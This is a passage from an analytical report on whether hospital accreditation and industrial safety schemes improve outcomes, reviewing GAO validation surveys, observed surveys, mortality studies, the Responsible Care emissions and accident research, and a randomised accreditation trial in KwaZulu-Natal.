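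Infection control, patients' rights, hospital governance and quality improvement came next on the list. In the 99 hospital surveys of fiscal 2019, accreditors missed serious infection-control problems 11 times, patients' rights problems 10 times and failures by the governing body 7 times. These problems matter more to the average patient than a gap in a smoke barrier, which can hurt patients only if there is a fire.

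The state teams miss problems too, as a third set of inspections suggests. Between fiscal 2019 and 2021, state agencies' complaint investigations produced 1,210 condition-level citations at accredited hospitals, including 388 for patients' rights and 206 for nursing services. Yet full validation surveys cited nursing services only three times in 99 hospitals in fiscal 2019 and once in 40 the year after. Some difference was expected, because complaints lead inspectors to hospitals where something has already gone wrong. But the gap also suggests that a full inspection, whoever carries it out, finds a missing sprinkler head more readily than nurses neglecting patients at night.

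### Sixty days, strict states and a crooked sample

The Joint Commission disputed GAO's conclusions. It argued that the two teams could have disagreed because of the time between their visits, the phasing in of new requirements, differences in how state inspectors interpreted the rules, and those inspectors' biases. It also complained that GAO had ignored the problems that Joint Commission surveyors found and state teams did not. GAO answered that hospitals might have fixed those problems before the second visit, and that its study was not meant to be a full assessment of the Joint Commission.

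The timing objection has some merit, and CMS lists the 60-day gap among the limitations of its own figures. A hospital can lose its infection-control nurse in two weeks, for example. But if change explained all 123 missed hospitals in GAO's sample, then 123 of 466 compliant hospitals, or 26 per cent, must have developed a serious deficiency within two months. At that rate, if no deficiencies were corrected, fewer than one hospital in 200 would still be compliant at the next full survey three years later. If 1 per cent of compliant hospitals developed a serious deficiency each month, change would account for about nine of the 123.

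Not every kind of deficiency can appear within 60 days. A building's construction, for example, seldom changes that quickly. At outpatient surgery centres in fiscal 2019 and 2020, state inspectors cited the fire-code category for construction 11 times, and accreditors had missed the problem in 10 of the 11 cases.

The objection could explain rapid decline if hospitals prepare hard for the accreditor and relax once the surveyors have left. In that case, the surveyors would not have been careless, but the certificate would be less useful to patients because it would describe conditions that the hospital maintains for only a few weeks every three years.

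The claim that inspectors disagree is better supported. Between fiscal 2000 and 2002, state teams in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45 per cent of their validation surveys. Teams in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10 per cent, and Louisiana's found none. Each state carried out at least 15 surveys. If Louisiana's hospitals had been failing at the national rate of 31 per cent, the chance of finding no serious deficiencies in 15 surveys would have been less than 1 per cent. It seems more likely that Louisiana's inspectors were lenient, or California's severe, or both, than that Louisiana had unusually good hospitals.

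So the state team's verdict is a second opinion, and GAO warned that state inspectors miss things. The figures make accreditors look better than they are by omitting problems that both teams missed, and worse whenever a strict state inspector failed an adequate hospital. The net effect is unknown, so the 78 per cent is not a precise measure of the Joint Commission's failings. The figures do show that two trained teams, applying broadly equivalent standards to the same hospital within two months, very often disagreed about whether it had a serious problem, which is a reason to worry about relying on a single inspection, whichever team was right.

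We would expect this pattern if accreditors were lenient with paying clients. But the two teams also differed in their methods, training and approach to fire safety, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to payment.

GAO agreed with the critics about the sampling. CMS started each year with a random draw, but a hospital's chance of selection then depended on its state and on the month of its accreditation survey. Many of the selected hospitals also dropped out of the sample. In fiscal 2002 CMS selected 235 hospitals and ended up with 112 usable surveys, because it had ordered a different kind of survey for some of them, state agencies had missed the 60-day deadline, or hospitals had closed or lost their deemed status. GAO concluded that its results applied only to the 500 hospitals in the sample, which might be better or worse than the rest.

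The samples are also small. Even if CMS had picked its hospitals purely at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 33 to 52 per cent for the fiscal 2019 rate of 42 per cent, and from about 30 to 60 per cent for the fiscal 2020 rate of 45 per cent. The rise between the two years is therefore no evidence that anything changed. Results for the smaller accreditors are close to meaningless. The rate for DNV, one of the Joint Commission's competitors, rose from 43 per cent, based on seven surveys, to 67 per cent, based on nine.

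CMS also concludes, wrongly, that smaller samples may produce higher disparity rates. Its example compares 12 misses in 77 surveys (16 per cent) with 12 misses in 38 (32 per cent), but an accreditor that misses 12 in 77 should miss about six in 38. A small sample makes the rate less reliable, so it can come out too high or too low. In fiscal 2020, when the pandemic cut the samples, the rate for surgery centres fell from 34 to 18 per cent.

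### Watching the surveyors instead

CMS began to redesign the programme in March 2018 because of what it called the "virtual stagnation" of disparity rates. Under the new method, observers go along on the accreditor's own survey instead of inspecting the hospital a second time, and score the surveyors' skill, knowledge and performance on a worksheet. CMS tested this in fiscal 2019, on 24 surveys according to the body of its report to Congress and 30 according to the covering memo. It paused the trial in August 2019, resumed it in fiscal 2024, and has promised to discuss the results in later reports.

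A final rule of June 2026 makes the change permanent. ASHE, the American society of hospital engineers, told its members that CMS is phasing out the second inspections, which it calls "look-back" surveys, to reduce the burden on providers. ACHC, one of the accreditors affected, notes in its summary, *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), that observed surveys are already in use. In a memo to state agencies, CMS (2026) says a "process disparity rate" will replace the old measure. An accreditor with an unacceptable score must submit a plan of correction within 10 business days and publish it, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*.

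Observation removes the timing objection because both teams see the hospital on the same day. An observer can also see how a surveyor misses a problem, for example by accepting a manager's word that the generator has been tested, whereas a second inspection shows only that the first team missed it. Hospitals no longer have to go through two full surveys in two months.

The weakness of observed surveys is that surveyors know they are being watched. GAO had already identified this problem in American nursing homes in 1999, where state surveyors may have worked more attentively when federal officials accompanied them, hiding how they usually performed. It made the same criticism of the Joint Commission's pilot of a new survey method in 2002 and 2003, in which a head-office observer accompanied every surveyor. Observed surveys show what an accreditor's staff can do, but the old second inspection,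 for all its faults, tested their everyday work because surveyors didn't know which hospitals a state team would revisit.

It is also harder for an observer to be independent. The state teams had to form their own view of a hospital without having seen the accreditor's findings. An observer sees the same parts of the hospital as the surveyor, meets the same escorts and hears the same explanations, and may be misled in the same way. Observers could still report serious deficiencies that the surveyor didn't cite, and the Joint Commission's *Proportion of Deemed Facilities Receiving Validation Surveys* describes a disparity rate calculated on that basis. But this rate cannot be compared with the earlier ones. If it is much lower than 42 per cent, the surveyors may have improved, or the measure may have become easier to pass. Running both methods on a few dozen hospitals would have helped to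 show which, at modest cost. For now, the latest published results from second inspections describe hospitals as they were before March 2020.

### Fewer deaths while the surveyors are in the building

Hospital staff also behave differently under observation, and there is evidence that this affects patients. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett et al., 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the week of an unannounced Joint Commission survey with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Mortality was slightly lower in the survey weeks.

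The study compares each hospital with itself a few weeks earlier or later, which avoids the selection effect that complicates comparisons of mortality at accredited and other hospitals. Surveyors were unlikely to have improved care themselves within days. The most plausible explanation is that staff were more careful, or less distracted, while surveyors were on the wards. The study could not identify which behaviour made the difference.

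If so, surveyors see a hospital performing somewhat better than usual, even when the survey is unannounced. The effect may be larger than the study suggests. Hospitals know roughly when a survey is due, and if staff were already more careful than usual in the preceding weeks, that would have narrowed the measured gap.

The result is also encouraging because these hospitals could evidently provide safer care with the staff and equipment they already had. Giving staff a lasting reason to pay that extra attention might improve safety more than a better survey would, although they might well get used to being watched if it happened every week.

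Survey reports are biased in the organisation's favour. A serious failing that surveyors find while everybody is trying hard is probably there the rest of the year. An orderly ward is weaker evidence of usual conditions, because surveyors cannot know what it looked like the week before.

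## Safety records of accredited and unaccredited organisations

Second inspections show how often accreditors miss problems in hospitals. Patients might still do better at accredited hospitals than at unaccredited ones. Researchers have compared death rates to find out, and in other industries they have compared injuries, accidents and pollution. Almost all of this research is observational, so each study needs some way to separate the effect of accreditation from existing differences between the organisations.

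### Four million admissions, and a comparison group with its own inspectors

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 American hospitals accredited by private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, with 1,063 surveyed by state agencies instead. It measured deaths within 30 days of admission and readmissions within 30 days of discharge, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six common operations. The study compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted the rates for patients' age, sex, poverty and other recorded illnesses, and for hospitals' size, ownership, teaching status and location.

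| Outcome, after adjustment | Accredited | State-surveyed | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.17 | 3.35 | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |

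Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality". This conclusion depends on the significance threshold they set in advance. Because they were testing four outcomes, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125, to limit false positives. The difference in mortality among medical patients had a P value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold but above theirs.

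The threshold is defensible, but the conclusion is worded too strongly. The best estimate is four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical admissions, a reduction of about 4 per cent, with an interval of one to eight fewer deaths. These figures fit a small benefit better than no benefit. Whether this small benefit exists matters little to somebody choosing a hospital, because death rates vary widely among accredited hospitals.

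Lam and colleagues found near-equal death rates at privately accredited hospitals and at hospitals reviewed by state inspectors. Because both groups were inspected, the study cannot show how patients would fare at a hospital that nobody inspected. The death rates could be this close if both kinds of inspection protect patients, or if neither does. One possible explanation is that private and state inspectors have come to use similar methods.

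### Testing the objection about small hospitals

According to PSQH's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*, the Joint Commission said in a formal response published by the *BMJ* that the study had compared "two radically different groups of hospitals". The surgeon Pellegrini (2019) argued the case at more length in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a signed column in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin. He pointed out that 93 per cent of the state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of the Joint Commission's. If large hospitals treat the most severely ill patients, and Medicare's billing records do not show how ill a patient was on arrival, the study would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are.

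The 93 per cent figure is correct (987 of 1,063), but small hospitals were common in both groups. Accreditors covered 1,216 hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, more than the state agencies did. Among critical access hospitals, which have 25 beds or fewer, 448 were accredited and 785 were state-surveyed. Both groups therefore had more than enough small hospitals of similar size for statistical adjustment for size to work among them.

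Lam and colleagues' estimate is mostly about small hospitals. Among hospitals with 100 beds or more, 2,121 were accredited and only 76 were state-surveyed, and all 234 major teaching hospitals were accredited. The estimate applies to large hospitals only if accreditation makes the same difference there, which can hardly be tested with these data. This is a real limit on the study because 96 per cent of the admissions were at accredited hospitals, many of them large.

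It is harder to settle whether differences in how ill patients were may have hidden a benefit of accreditation. If accreditation cut deaths among medical patients by 10 per cent, the death rate would fall from 10.6 to about 9.5 per cent of admissions. For Lam and colleagues to find 10.2 per cent instead, patients at accredited hospitals would have to be about 7 per cent more likely to die for reasons missing from the billing records. That is possible, and further analysis of the same records could not rule it out.

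However, unrecorded differences can also make accredited hospitals look better than they are. Lam and colleagues expected this because hospitals with more money are more likely to seek accreditation. Larger hospitals may also record their patients' other illnesses more thoroughly, which makes the patients look sicker in the records and lowers the hospital's adjusted death rate. Kidney failure was recorded for 22 per cent of patients at accredited hospitals and 16 per cent at state-surveyed ones, so either the patients or the record-keeping differed.

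Pellegrini is most convincing on surgery. Four of the six operations, including coronary bypass, are rare in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. The equal death rates after surgery therefore come mostly from hip operations, after which 0.5 per cent of patients died at accredited hospitals and 0.6 per cent at the others. These rates are almost no evidence about heart surgery.

He is less convincing when he uses the same data himself. He wrote that the difference between the groups "eliminates any chance of valid results", but then applied the gaps in medical deaths and readmissions to more than three million patients and credited Joint Commission hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. These totals are invalid if the comparison is, and even if it is valid, they assume that accreditation, rather than the hospitals' wealth or location, produced the whole gap.

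Lam and colleagues report two checks, both on timing. They had matched deaths in 2014 with survey dates from 2014 to 2017, so the recorded accreditation status of some hospitals could date from after the deaths. They got similar results with 2015 deaths, and again when they included only hospitals accredited in 2014 and their patients in 2015. They do not report repeating the analysis on small hospitals alone, which would have answered much of the criticism.

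A hospital's choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. Medical death rates were 10.1 per cent at Joint Commission hospitals and 10.3 per cent at those with other private accreditors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* (Kato and Zikos, 2022) compared 2,764 hospitals by accreditor on six causes of death and six kinds of infection. After adjustment for hospital characteristics, the only remaining difference was slightly more deaths from chronic lung disease at hospitals accredited by DNV. Even if all the accreditors were identical, a comparison of 12 outcomes would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine.

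### Studies that come out in accreditation's favour

Comparing a hospital with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other hospitals. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* examines South Korean hospitals that were newly accredited in 2014. Significantly fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke after the hospitals were accredited than before. The hospitals' staffing and the characteristics of their patients changed little between the two periods, so neither explains the fall.

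This design can't separate the effect of accreditation from the effects of anything else that changed around 2014. Treatment of heart attacks and strokes has been improving for decades, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Researchers would need to compare the accredited hospitals with similar ones that stayed unaccredited over the same years.

The Korean researchers also found that hospitals meeting the criteria for patient care, the central part of the assessment, had lower death rates than those that did not. Lam and colleagues report a similar result from Denmark, where Falstie-Jensen and colleagues studied 31 hospitals. Fully accredited hospitals had lower mortality and shorter stays than partially accredited ones, though acute readmissions did not differ.

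Both findings suggest that a hospital's grade against the standards gives information about patient survival that its accreditation status alone does not. They do not show that the standards save lives, since a well-run hospital will tend both to satisfy assessors and to keep its patients alive.

Reviews of the whole literature are more favourable to accreditation than Lam and colleagues' findings. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. All the studies that found lower mortality by comparing hospitals examined either the Joint Commission's scheme or the Danish one. The Joint Commission's own review, which Pellegrini cites, covered all kinds of accreditation and certification and classed 135 of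 170 articles (79 per cent) as favourable.

Tallies of study findings give a study of 31 hospitals the same weight as one of 4,400. They also leave out unpublished results, and results that favour a popular scheme may be easier to publish. Reviewers must decide what each study found, too. Kato and Zikos, for example, cite Lam and colleagues as part of the "conclusive" evidence that accredited hospitals have better quality scores, but Lam and colleagues found no meaningful association between accreditation and mortality.

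Many of the positive studies use process measures, which record whether staff gave the recommended care. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals on 16 of these in 2004 and 2008. Four of its five authors worked for the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and also collects and publishes such measures. According to Kato and Zikos, hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission scored better by 2008 and had improved more, though Lam and colleagues describe the advantage as marginal. Hospitals are likely to do well on measures that their accreditor emphasises, and their better scores are some evidence that accreditation changes behaviour. But patients may not live longer as a result, because better processes do not always lead to better outcomes.

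Most of these studies would also miss a short-lived effect, such as the dip in deaths that Barnett and colleagues found in survey weeks. One survey week is less than 1 per cent of a three-year cycle, so even a large improvement confined to that week would be hard to detect in an annual death rate.

### Injury counts at certified workplaces

Outside health care, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) is the study that deals most directly with selection. It concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. A certified company must have certain processes, such as ways of finding hazards and following up incidents, but the standard sets no limit on the number of injuries. The study combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury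 data for individual workplaces.

The study found that workplaces adopting the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces without it, and that their numbers fell further after certification. On average, a buyer who used the certificate to pick a safer supplier would have been right, as would a manager who adopted the standard to reduce injuries.

Invented figures can show how to separate the effect of certification from selection. Suppose certified sites had 4 injuries per 100 workers in the year before certification, and comparable sites had 5. Two years later, the rates are 3 and 4.5. The gap of 1 before certification cannot be due to the certificate, so it is selection. The rate then fell by 1 at certified sites and by 0.5 at the others, so the effect of certification is the difference of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the later year would attribute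 the whole gap of 1.5 to certification, which is three times its effect.

This method assumes that, without certification, the certified sites would have improved at the same pace as the rest. A company that hires an energetic safety director may get the certificate and fix its machines in the same year, and the method would then attribute the director's work to certification. Injury counts also come from the employer's own records, and certification may make these more complete or may discourage reports that would look bad at the next audit.

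The result still deserves considerable weight. Injuries at work are common enough to count, the comparison covers workplaces before and after accreditation, and the two effects are in the same direction. It is the best observational evidence of the kind that accreditors need, although it covers everyday injuries, not disasters.

### A chemical industry code without auditors

By contrast, the American chemical industry's main safety scheme, Responsible Care, ran for more than a decade without outside checks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association set it up in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency response.

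*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how loose the obligations were. The codes required firms to run programmes and employ certain specialists, but let each firm set its own targets. A company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a form signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

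King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so they weighted each chemical by the inverse of the spill size that triggers an emergency report. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

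Big plants emit more than small ones, so for every branch of the industry in every year they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score is its actual emissions minus this figure. A positive score means that the plant is dirty for its size and trade.

Firms with worse scores were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms and those in the dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this. A firm with a poor record has more to gain from a membership that makes it look like other firms, and if something goes wrong it can say that it was following accepted practice. In 1990, then, membership was a sign that a firm was slightly dirtier than its peers. Membership failed Spence's condition for an informative signal, that it should be easier for better firms to acquire,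 because it was easy for every firm to join.

Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members in the first set of models. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences between firms. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer significant. This test had little data because it relies only on firms that joined or left, and membership had grown only from 130 to 160 firms in six years. King and Lenox cautiously concluded that a harmful effect was uncertain but a beneficial one was unlikely.

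The chemical industry as a whole began improving faster after 1990 and cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members of Responsible Care kept improving at the same pace as before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. Non-members may instead have sped up for unrelated reasons.

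### More pollution and fewer accidents

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) re-examined the question using data up to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It handled selection differently, using instrumental variables. These are factors that make a firm more likely to join but can't affect the outcome in any other way, so they work a little like a lottery.

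Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical to explain one of its instruments. Local pressure at a Dow plant in New Jersey may force it to clean up, which makes it cheaper for the whole company to join Responsible Care. Dow's Louisiana plant then becomes a member though nothing in Louisiana has changed, so researchers can see how membership affects pollution there. The instrument fails if engineers in New Jersey share what they have learned with the Louisiana plant, because its emissions would then fall for another reason. The economists ran a statistical check on the assumption that this does not happen.

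Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that plants owned by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of other firms. Emissions across the sample were falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. An earlier draft, covering 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most specifications and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in several. No version found that membership reduced pollution.

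The draft also criticises King and Lenox's data. They estimated plant size in earlier years partly from the ratio of one year's production to the previous year's, which plants report themselves. Many reported it carelessly, so a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors tend to hide real effects, which may be another reason why King and Lenox's firm-by-firm test was inconclusive.

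Differences in how carefully organisations report could bias all of these studies. Plants report their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members of Responsible Care may have reported more carefully. A scheme that improved only the honesty of reporting would make its members appear dirtier. Accident figures are less prone to this bias because deaths are hard to overlook.

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. Their main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. They counted only accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

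That estimate is fragile. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the slides for the study, shows that in the raw data member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. The reduction appears only after the model adjusts for the kind of firm that joins. The model implies that without Responsible Care, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. Members did run large and dirty plants, but that is a big difference to attribute to selection.

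The estimate also rests on 304 accidents, about 126 at member plants, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimated effect on fatal accidents alone was smaller and could easily be due to chance. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants to similar non-members, the estimated reduction was smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so membership would have lowered it by about 30 per cent.

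Matching adjusts only for differences that appear in the data, so if members' plants were more dangerous in ways that nobody measured, 0.66 is too low. The larger figure depends on an instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law requires firms to cut those pollutants anyway, so the pollution code costs less for firms with a larger share, and they are more likely to join. The economists argue that scrubbing chemicals out of exhaust air has nothing to do with guarding machines or relieving pressure in tanks. However, if new emission controls came with newer and safer equipment, the law would have caused part of the reduction. The most reasonable reading seems to be a moderate fall in accidents, nearer the lower figure, though it remains possible that there was no fall at all.

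Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the split to companies recovering the cost of safety improvements more reliably than the cost of cutting emissions. Accidents cost a company money in insurance and liability, and managers can prevent some of them by being more attentive. Responsible Care directed their attention to safety, since chief executives signed the annual reports, plants audited themselves, and the heads of leading firms put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. Cutting emissions requires new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so a firm that spent the money might get little back.

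The programme changed after the period these data cover. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore limit their warning to schemes modelled on Responsible Care before 2002 and to sectors without independent certification.

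### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Outside audit of members | Compared with | Measure | Result for accredited or member sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | yes | hospitals under state inspection | deaths within 30 days | 4% fewer for medical conditions, equal after surgery |
| South Korean study | yes | the same hospitals earlier | heart attack and stroke deaths | fewer |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | yes | comparable uncertified workplaces | injuries and illnesses | fewer beforehand, then a further fall |
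| King and Lenox | no | other chemical firms | toxic emissions | higher beforehand, no faster improvement |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | no | equivalent chemical plants | toxic emissions | 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | no | equivalent chemical plants | serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |

Outside audits probably affect which organisations join a scheme, but the evidence that they make a scheme better at improving its members' safety is weaker. All three audited schemes show at least a small advantage, while both studies of emissions under the unaudited scheme, Responsible Care, show none. Poor performers have no reason to stay away from an unaudited scheme, and the dirtier firms did join Responsible Care. The audited OHSAS 18001 certificate went to workplaces that were already safer. However, Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without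 outside audits, and the schemes also differ in industry, decade and outcome measured.

Sanctions are the other usual explanation. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial evaluation also appears to be necessary. An auditor's finding changes little if nothing follows from it, and an association that relies on self-assessment has no grounds for expelling members. In principle, American hospitals face a severe sanction, the loss of Medicare income, but accreditors very rarely deny accreditation. The small difference that Lam and colleagues found is about what one would expect from a threat so seldom carried out.

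How safe a scheme's members appear depends at least as much on the outcome measured as on the scheme. For the same companies in the same years, Responsible Care looks useful or harmful depending on whether one counts accidents or emissions. Hospital accreditation looks better on process measures, which accreditors check, than on deaths, which they mostly do not. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right about why the Responsible Care results differ, members improve fastest where improvement also saves them money. A scheme's record on accidents that injure its members' workers would then be a poor guide to how well it protects people living nearby.

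These results may not apply to industries without a government regulator, because the organisations outside the schemes were regulated too. State agencies inspected the unaccredited hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study, and the non-member chemical plants answered to the same environmental and workplace regulators as the members. The studies therefore measure what a voluntary scheme adds to existing government oversight. In an industry without that oversight, the same scheme could do more good, because it would be the only check, or less, because no regulator would back it up.

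## Randomised trials of accreditation, auditing and inspection

A lottery avoids the selection effect that biases comparisons of safety records, because chance decides who takes part. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a subcommittee of Congress by Levine (2012), an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this effect with the Voluntary Protection Programs. This US government scheme recognises good safety management and admits only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose that 100 firms with average rates adopt the scheme's methods, and the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck and others more, and only the lucky ones can join. The members will then have below-average injury rates that have fallen since they adopted the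 methods, so even a researcher who followed each member over time would wrongly credit the scheme.

### Twenty hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), a private non-profit body, to run an accreditation programme in its public hospitals. The province let researchers decide by lottery which hospitals would start first. The researchers drew 20 of the province's 53 acute hospitals, balanced by size. Ten entered the programme at once and ten waited about two years. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports the results.

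The programme included a good deal of coaching. COHSASA's staff explained the standards, helped each hospital score itself against about 6,000 criteria, and then helped it correct its failings, which usually takes 18 months to two years. A separate team, usually a doctor, a nurse and an administrator, then surveyed the hospital for about three days. To win full accreditation, a hospital had to meet the critical criteria and score at least 80 per cent in every service. A survey without the coaching would probably have changed less.

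Hospitals in the programme raised their average compliance with the standards from 48 to 78 per cent, while the hospitals waiting to join stayed at 43 per cent. On the 424 criteria that COHSASA considers critical, the programme hospitals went from 38 to 76 per cent and the others from 37 to 38. Resuscitation services improved most, from 31 to 83 per cent. The standards were demanding, and only one hospital achieved full accreditation before the study ended.

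COHSASA supplied all these scores but measured the two groups differently. In the programme hospitals, staff assessed their own hospital at the start, COHSASA's surveyors checked and corrected the scores, and outside contract surveyors did the final survey. In the waiting hospitals, COHSASA's own surveyors did both surveys, and staff had not received the standards. Staff who know the criteria can have the right documents ready, so some of the 30-point gain may reflect better preparation for the survey.

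A separate research team measured eight indicators of quality, which South African and American experts had chosen. Each runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Programme hospitals | Waiting hospitals | Difference in change | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with COHSASA's standards | 48 → 78 | 43 → 43 | +30 | <0.001 |
| Nurses' view of their hospital | 59 → 61 | 61 → 57 | +5.7 | 0.03 |
| Patient satisfaction | 87 → 92 | 87 → 90 | +1.5 | 0.48 |
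| Patients' education about their medicines | 43 → 43 | 42 → 40 | +1.7 | 0.40 |
| Medical records that staff could find | 85 → 78 | 79 → 68 | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47 → 49 | 49 → 45 | +5.7 | 0.11 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | 70 → 73 | 65 → 70 | −1.9 | 0.49 |
| Labelling of drugs on wards | 66 → 82 | 46 → 50 | +11.8 | 0.11 |
| Sanitation | 60 → 63 | 50 → 56 | −2.4 | 0.64 |

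The median of the eight effects is 2.4 points, less than a tenth of the gain in compliance. Only the nurses' opinions differed significantly, mainly because they worsened at the waiting hospitals. If the programme had affected none of the eight outcomes and the outcomes were independent, there would still have been about a 22 per cent chance of at least one P value that low.

Compliance scores could rise while conditions on the wards changed little. Compliance with the infection-control standards rose from 45 to 88 per cent in the programme hospitals, but the share of their wards with soap went only from 42 to 44 per cent, and the share of working toilets fell from 85 to 77 per cent. More drug containers carried a batch number and an expiry date, but the share of drugs on the wards that had expired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, because of one hospital where 58 per cent were out of date.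 COHSASA could not buy soap for the hospitals, because the province controlled their budgets.

The researchers developed the indicators late, so they first measured them about ten months after COHSASA's baseline survey in the programme hospitals, and again only about nine months later. The change between the two measurements would therefore miss any early gains. Because a lottery chose the programme hospitals, it is also fair to compare the final scores, which include early gains. The programme hospitals finished ahead on all eight indicators. The gap was 32 points for drug labelling, but the median gap was only about 4 points, compared with 35 for compliance with the standards. Some of that 4-point lead may be luck, since the programme hospitals had also scored 5 points higher on the standards at the outset.

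In a commentary published with the trial, COHSASA's chief executive and two co-authors blamed the weak results on this timing and on poor planning by the research team. They had an interest in the outcome, but they were right about the timing. Salmon and colleagues replied in part that hospitals with a longer gap between the two measurements did no better, and that the only hospital to win full accreditation had not improved significantly on the indicators either.

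The trial was also too small to detect modest improvements in care. The researchers had calculated that three hospitals in each group would be enough to detect a 25-point rise in compliance, and they chose ten per group to cover every size of hospital. The plausible range for the true effect on the completeness of medical records, calculated from the P value, runs from slightly negative to about 13 points. It is therefore unlikely that care improved as much as compliance did, but a smaller benefit is possible.

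The trial also provides no evidence about deaths or infections. The researchers dropped neonatal mortality because hospitals recorded it differently, and some reported transferring babies who had in fact died. They dropped surgical infections because only nine of the 20 hospitals operated regularly and many records lacked the information needed.

Little other research of this quality exists. Reviewers for Cochrane, an international network that compiles systematic reviews of health research, looked for rigorous studies of external inspection in health care and could include only two. One was the KwaZulu-Natal trial, and the other was a non-randomised time series covering every acute hospital trust in England. The reviewers could not combine the two results statistically.

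### Auditors who wrote down numbers just under the limit

The standards in KwaZulu-Natal covered thousands of things, many of them hard to verify. Pollution is easier to verify, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with the figure an auditor reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made this comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

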